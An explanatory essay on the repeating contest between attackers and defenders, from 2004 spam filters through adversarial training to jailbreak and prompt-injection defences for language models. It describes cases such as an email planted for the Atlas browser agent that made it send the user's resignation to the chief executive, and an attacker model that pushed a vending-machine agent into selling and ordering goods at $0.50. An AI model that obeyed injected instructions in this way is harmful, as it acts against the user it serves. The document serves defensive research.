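1. The spammer trains a plain naive Bayes model on the filter's latest decisions, to get an approximate copy of the filter.
2. The spammer finds the cheapest edits that get the original spam past this copy.
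3. The defender builds an aware filter that expects those edits and sorts the mail with it.
4. The filter's decisions become the training data for the spammer's next copy.

The aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round. But the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's average payoff alternated between two values.

The innocent words cause this. A word helps the spammer if it is common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. When the spammer adds it to many messages, it becomes common in spam, so the next model treats it as a sign of spam. The spammer then stops using the word, and it becomes rare in spam and useful again.

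Suppose each word on two lists, A and B, occurs in 5% of legitimate messages. Each word on list A occurs in 0.5% of unedited spam, and each word on list B in 0.7%. In each round, the spammer edits half of the spam by adding the words from whichever list the current model treats as stronger evidence of legitimate mail. The next model learns its weights only from that round's mail.

| Round | List the spammer adds | Weight of an A word afterwards | Weight of a B word afterwards |
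|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| 1 | A | +2.3 | −2.0 |
| 2 | B | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| 3 | A | +2.3 | −2.0 |

The spammer has a slightly better list in odd rounds than in even ones, so the filter's payoff would alternate here too.

Dalvi and colleagues considered the copy a fair stand-in because it performed about as well as the real filter, but a copy can perform similarly without having the same weaknesses. A spammer who examined the aware filter itself might have noticed that it lets some unedited spam through, and these rounds leave out that possibility.

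### Weights that flip every round

The same thing can happen in adversarial training. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear classifier that the defender refits completely to each new attack.

In an example from Tsipras and colleagues, weak features lean towards the correct class by 0.03 on average. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.06 moves that average to −0.03, so the refitted classifier gives these features negative weights. The best attack on the new classifier then moves the average to 0.09, and the next refit makes the weights positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that a nonzero weight on such a feature never keeps its sign in the next round. If there are enough of these features and the penalty on large weights is high enough, training never converges.

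Yet this game has an equilibrium, and the classifier at equilibrium gives the weak features no weight. The defender can find a robust classifier by putting the exact worst case into the loss, which is possible for a linear model. PGD training falls between this approach and full retraining against each attack, because it takes only a small step before computing a new attack. The proof therefore applies more directly to a developer who fully retrains a model between releases than to the steps within one training run.

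### Keeping the old attacks

In the example with two lists, the spammer can return to list A because the filter no longer detects it. If the defender trains on the mail from both rounds, each list appears in about a quarter of the spam and every word on either list has a weight of about 1.6, so the spammer needs a third list.

In what game theorists call *fictitious play*, each side responds to the average of the other's past moves. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in a zero-sum game with finitely many moves, the players' average behaviour approaches an equilibrium. The spam game is general-sum, so her proof does not cover it.

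Averaging also dilutes old attacks. Once the spammer has used eleven lists like A, each list appears in 5% of the accumulated spam, as often as in legitimate mail, so its words have a weight of zero. After twenty lists the weight is −0.5, and the oldest words are useful to the spammer again. RAD stores every attack and makes the classifier fit all of them, which should reduce the dilution. But a filter that treats twenty lists of ordinary words as suspicious will probably block more legitimate mail.

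Training on accumulated attacks thus makes it harder for the attacker to reuse old tricks, but it helps much less against tricks that nobody has used yet.

### When min-max training would end the cycle

Min-max training is also meant to cover tricks that attackers have not yet used. If the worst-case loss is low, an attacker who studies the finished network cannot switch to another list of words that works, because the defender has already accounted for every permitted change.

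To apply this argument to a deployed model, let $\hat R$ be the loss on the attacks found in training, $R_{\max}$ the true worst case on the training inputs, $R_{\text{new}}$ the true worst case on new inputs, and $R_{\text{real}}$ the loss on what attackers actually send. Then

$$R_{\text{real}}=\hat R+(R_{\max}-\hat R)+(R_{\text{new}}-R_{\max})+(R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{new}}).$$

The training loss is a good guide to the loss after deployment only if three premises hold:

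- **The permitted set covers real attacks.** $R_{\text{real}}$ then can't exceed $R_{\text{new}}$.
- **The inner search comes near the maximum.** $R_{\max}$ is then close to $\hat R$.
- **The result generalises to new inputs.** $R_{\text{new}}$ is then close to $R_{\max}$.

Even if all three premises hold, $\hat R$ may be high. They imply that an attacker who adapts will do little better than the simulated one, but that doesn't make the model safe if the simulated one usually succeeds.

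### Attacks outside the permitted set

For images, adversarial training usually uses small shifts in every colour value. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that training only on these shifts gives limited robustness to attacks whose size is limited under a different measure of distance.

Nobody can write down the permitted set for a language model in advance, so in practice it consists of whatever the attacker produces during training. OpenAI's experience suggests that this leaves a lot out. Wallace and colleagues report that as the company scaled up the training of its attacker, GPT-Red, it kept finding new threats that could break existing models. Further training then made the models much more robust to those threats too.

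The defender can also overlook part of what the attacker wants. Many language models now work as agents, which plan, store notes and operate other software. Mia and colleagues found that an agent's plans, memory and use of tools could remain unsafe even when a defence had removed the harmful content from its final reply. A defender who scores only the reply would conclude that such an attack had failed.

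### Attacks that the search missed

A low training loss can also mean that the search was poor. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers that were accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 and were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven of them had *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that the attacker could no longer follow the gradient to find damaging changes, although such changes still existed.

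One of the seven defences replaced each colour value with a list of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.69. A small shift in the value usually leaves the list unchanged, so the gradient gives PGD no direction to follow. Its inventors had measured 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients, and accuracy fell to 0%. Their attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for five other defences, and to 55% for the seventh.

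The remaining two defences relied on adversarial training, and their published claims held up. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues still classified 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, close to the reported figure. This is good evidence that PGD had come near the maximum loss on that network, and that the cycle can stop when everyone accepts the same permitted set.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack's search has failed: a one-step attack beats one with many steps, an attacker without access to the gradients beats one who has them, or accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit. A defence can show none of these signs and still be weak, because a single working attack is enough to defeat it.

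### Inputs that training did not contain

The third premise fails badly for the same PGD-trained network, which did far worse on attacked test images than on attacked training images. An attacker can choose which input to alter, so they can look for one the network handles poorly.

For language models, new inputs include new types of task. GPT-5.6 resisted nearly all of GPT-Red's direct injections but did much worse in tests on types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training. Those tests also used GPT-Red's strongest attacks, so the change of task explains only part of the difference.

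### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

Failures like those of 2018 led to the rule that defences should be tested against attackers who know the defence and adapt to it. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) credits Tramèr and colleagues with establishing the rule for images, and applies it to chat models. A fixed list of known jailbreaks can't reveal where a new defence fails, because whoever wrote the list had never seen that defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

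*AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a defence that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it, but doesn't test it against attackers who adapt to it. The paper distinguishes attackers who don't know about the defence, attackers who know that some defence exists, and attackers who know the exact rewriting rule. The experiments used fixed attacks, so they measured resistance only to attackers who don't know about the defence. The paper says so and claims no robustness against attackers who know the rule.

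A common reply to such findings is that products combine several defences rather than relying on the model alone. Evaluations from 2026 give this some support. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to make models reveal secrets. Over more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user received it, was the only defence that held, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

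However, a program can search a reply for a known secret, while a harmful answer has no fixed wording to search for. The result is therefore more relevant to protecting passwords than to refusing dangerous requests.

Other defences leave the model unchanged and restrict the actions an agent can take. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing these defences against an attacker who knows the restrictions. The testers would record successful attacks, how much useful work the agent still does, and how often it asks the user for approval. A system that asks for approval of every action could score well if only security were measured, but its users would soon stop reading the requests.

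*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports a test of Gemini Flash 3.6 with Google's surrounding defences in place. An adaptive attacker limited to 25 queries succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios. This rate is low, but it applies only to that attacker and query limit, and stronger attackers did better against a range of models in the same study.

An attacker can also adapt by practising on a simulated copy of the target, which a provider that monitors only its own service would not see. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, along with a simulated copy of it. After practising on the copy, GPT-Red attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, having the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling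 another customer's order.

### Retraining after release

If attackers will keep finding new methods, the defender can try to shorten the time for which each one works. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with a guard model, which checks each prompt before the chat model receives it. They used six known types of jailbreak and retrained the guard as follows:

1. Collect one successful example of each type.
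2. Have a language model write about 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful requests.
3. Train the guard on these imitations and on ordinary requests.
4. Set the guard's threshold so that it refuses about as many legitimate requests as before.

The retrained guard reduced the success rate of the same six types of attack by a factor of more than 240. The reduction was more than 15-fold for variants it had not seen, such as requests in Morse code when the examples had used other codes. With the imitations, attacks of both kinds together succeeded about 1.3% of the time, compared with about 12% without them.

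The imitations act as a permitted set around an attack that has already happened. The language model only samples from this set and doesn't search for the worst member. Peng and colleagues also fixed the variants in advance, so no attacker saw the retrained guard and responded to it. Their test, like the one from 2004, therefore covers only one round of the cycle. They acknowledge that attackers who learn how the guard is retrained might design jailbreaks to exploit the process.

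The approach also requires the provider to notice the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that a later check of the replies will reveal it. They warn that rapid response alone may not be enough when a single answer can cause serious harm. Blocking a method a day after its discovery works better against an attacker who needs weeks of help from the model than against one who needs a single answer.

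Developers therefore also try to find attacks before anyone else does. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), a summary of the white paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), describes an automated attacker that constantly probes Gemini with injections. Several defences that had worked against simple attacks became much less effective once the attacker adapted to them. Google DeepMind then trained Gemini to ignore injections that had succeeded. This lowered the attack success rate without much effect on normal tasks. The company says no model is completely immune, and that it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

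OpenAI set up a similar loop for its Atlas browser agent, which reads web pages and email and acts on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker could try each injection on a simulated agent and read the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. In one attack, the attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

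The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with people or in outside reports. After the attacker discovered a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained the agent against them and released the new version to all Atlas users. The company still considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Later models show no sign of the two-value cycle of 2004. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's success rate has fallen with each new model. An early version of GPT-Red discovered attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, and GPT-5.6 still resists most of them. So OpenAI seems to have preserved its models' resistance to an old attack while training them against newer ones. The falling success rates don't show how well the models would resist an attacker with different methods.

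### What remains manual

In 2004, each time spammers learned to beat a filter, the only remedy was to rebuild it by hand. Dalvi and colleagues wanted to make rebuilding faster and cheaper, but they wrote that "complete automation will never be possible" because attackers are resourceful and unpredictable.

Developers have since automated much of the work, using programs to look for attacks, write variations on them and produce the data for retraining. In scenarios unlike those in its training, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 84% of the time, compared with 13% for human testers. But it may have missed some of the attacks that people found. OpenAI still uses human and outside testers. The company says that experts at the UK AI Security Institute attacked a prototype of its safeguards against biological misuse in repeated rounds, and that it strengthened the prototype between rounds.

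Training GPT-Red to automate attacks took a vast amount of computation, whereas the 2004 filter took less than 5 milliseconds to allow for the spammer's edits to an email. People still decide what the automated attacker should look for. Dalvi and colleagues suggested that they might add new features to the filter between rounds to capture tricks that the old features could not. At OpenAI, the corresponding task is to write new scenarios for GPT-Red, each specifying what the attacker controls and what counts as a successful attack.
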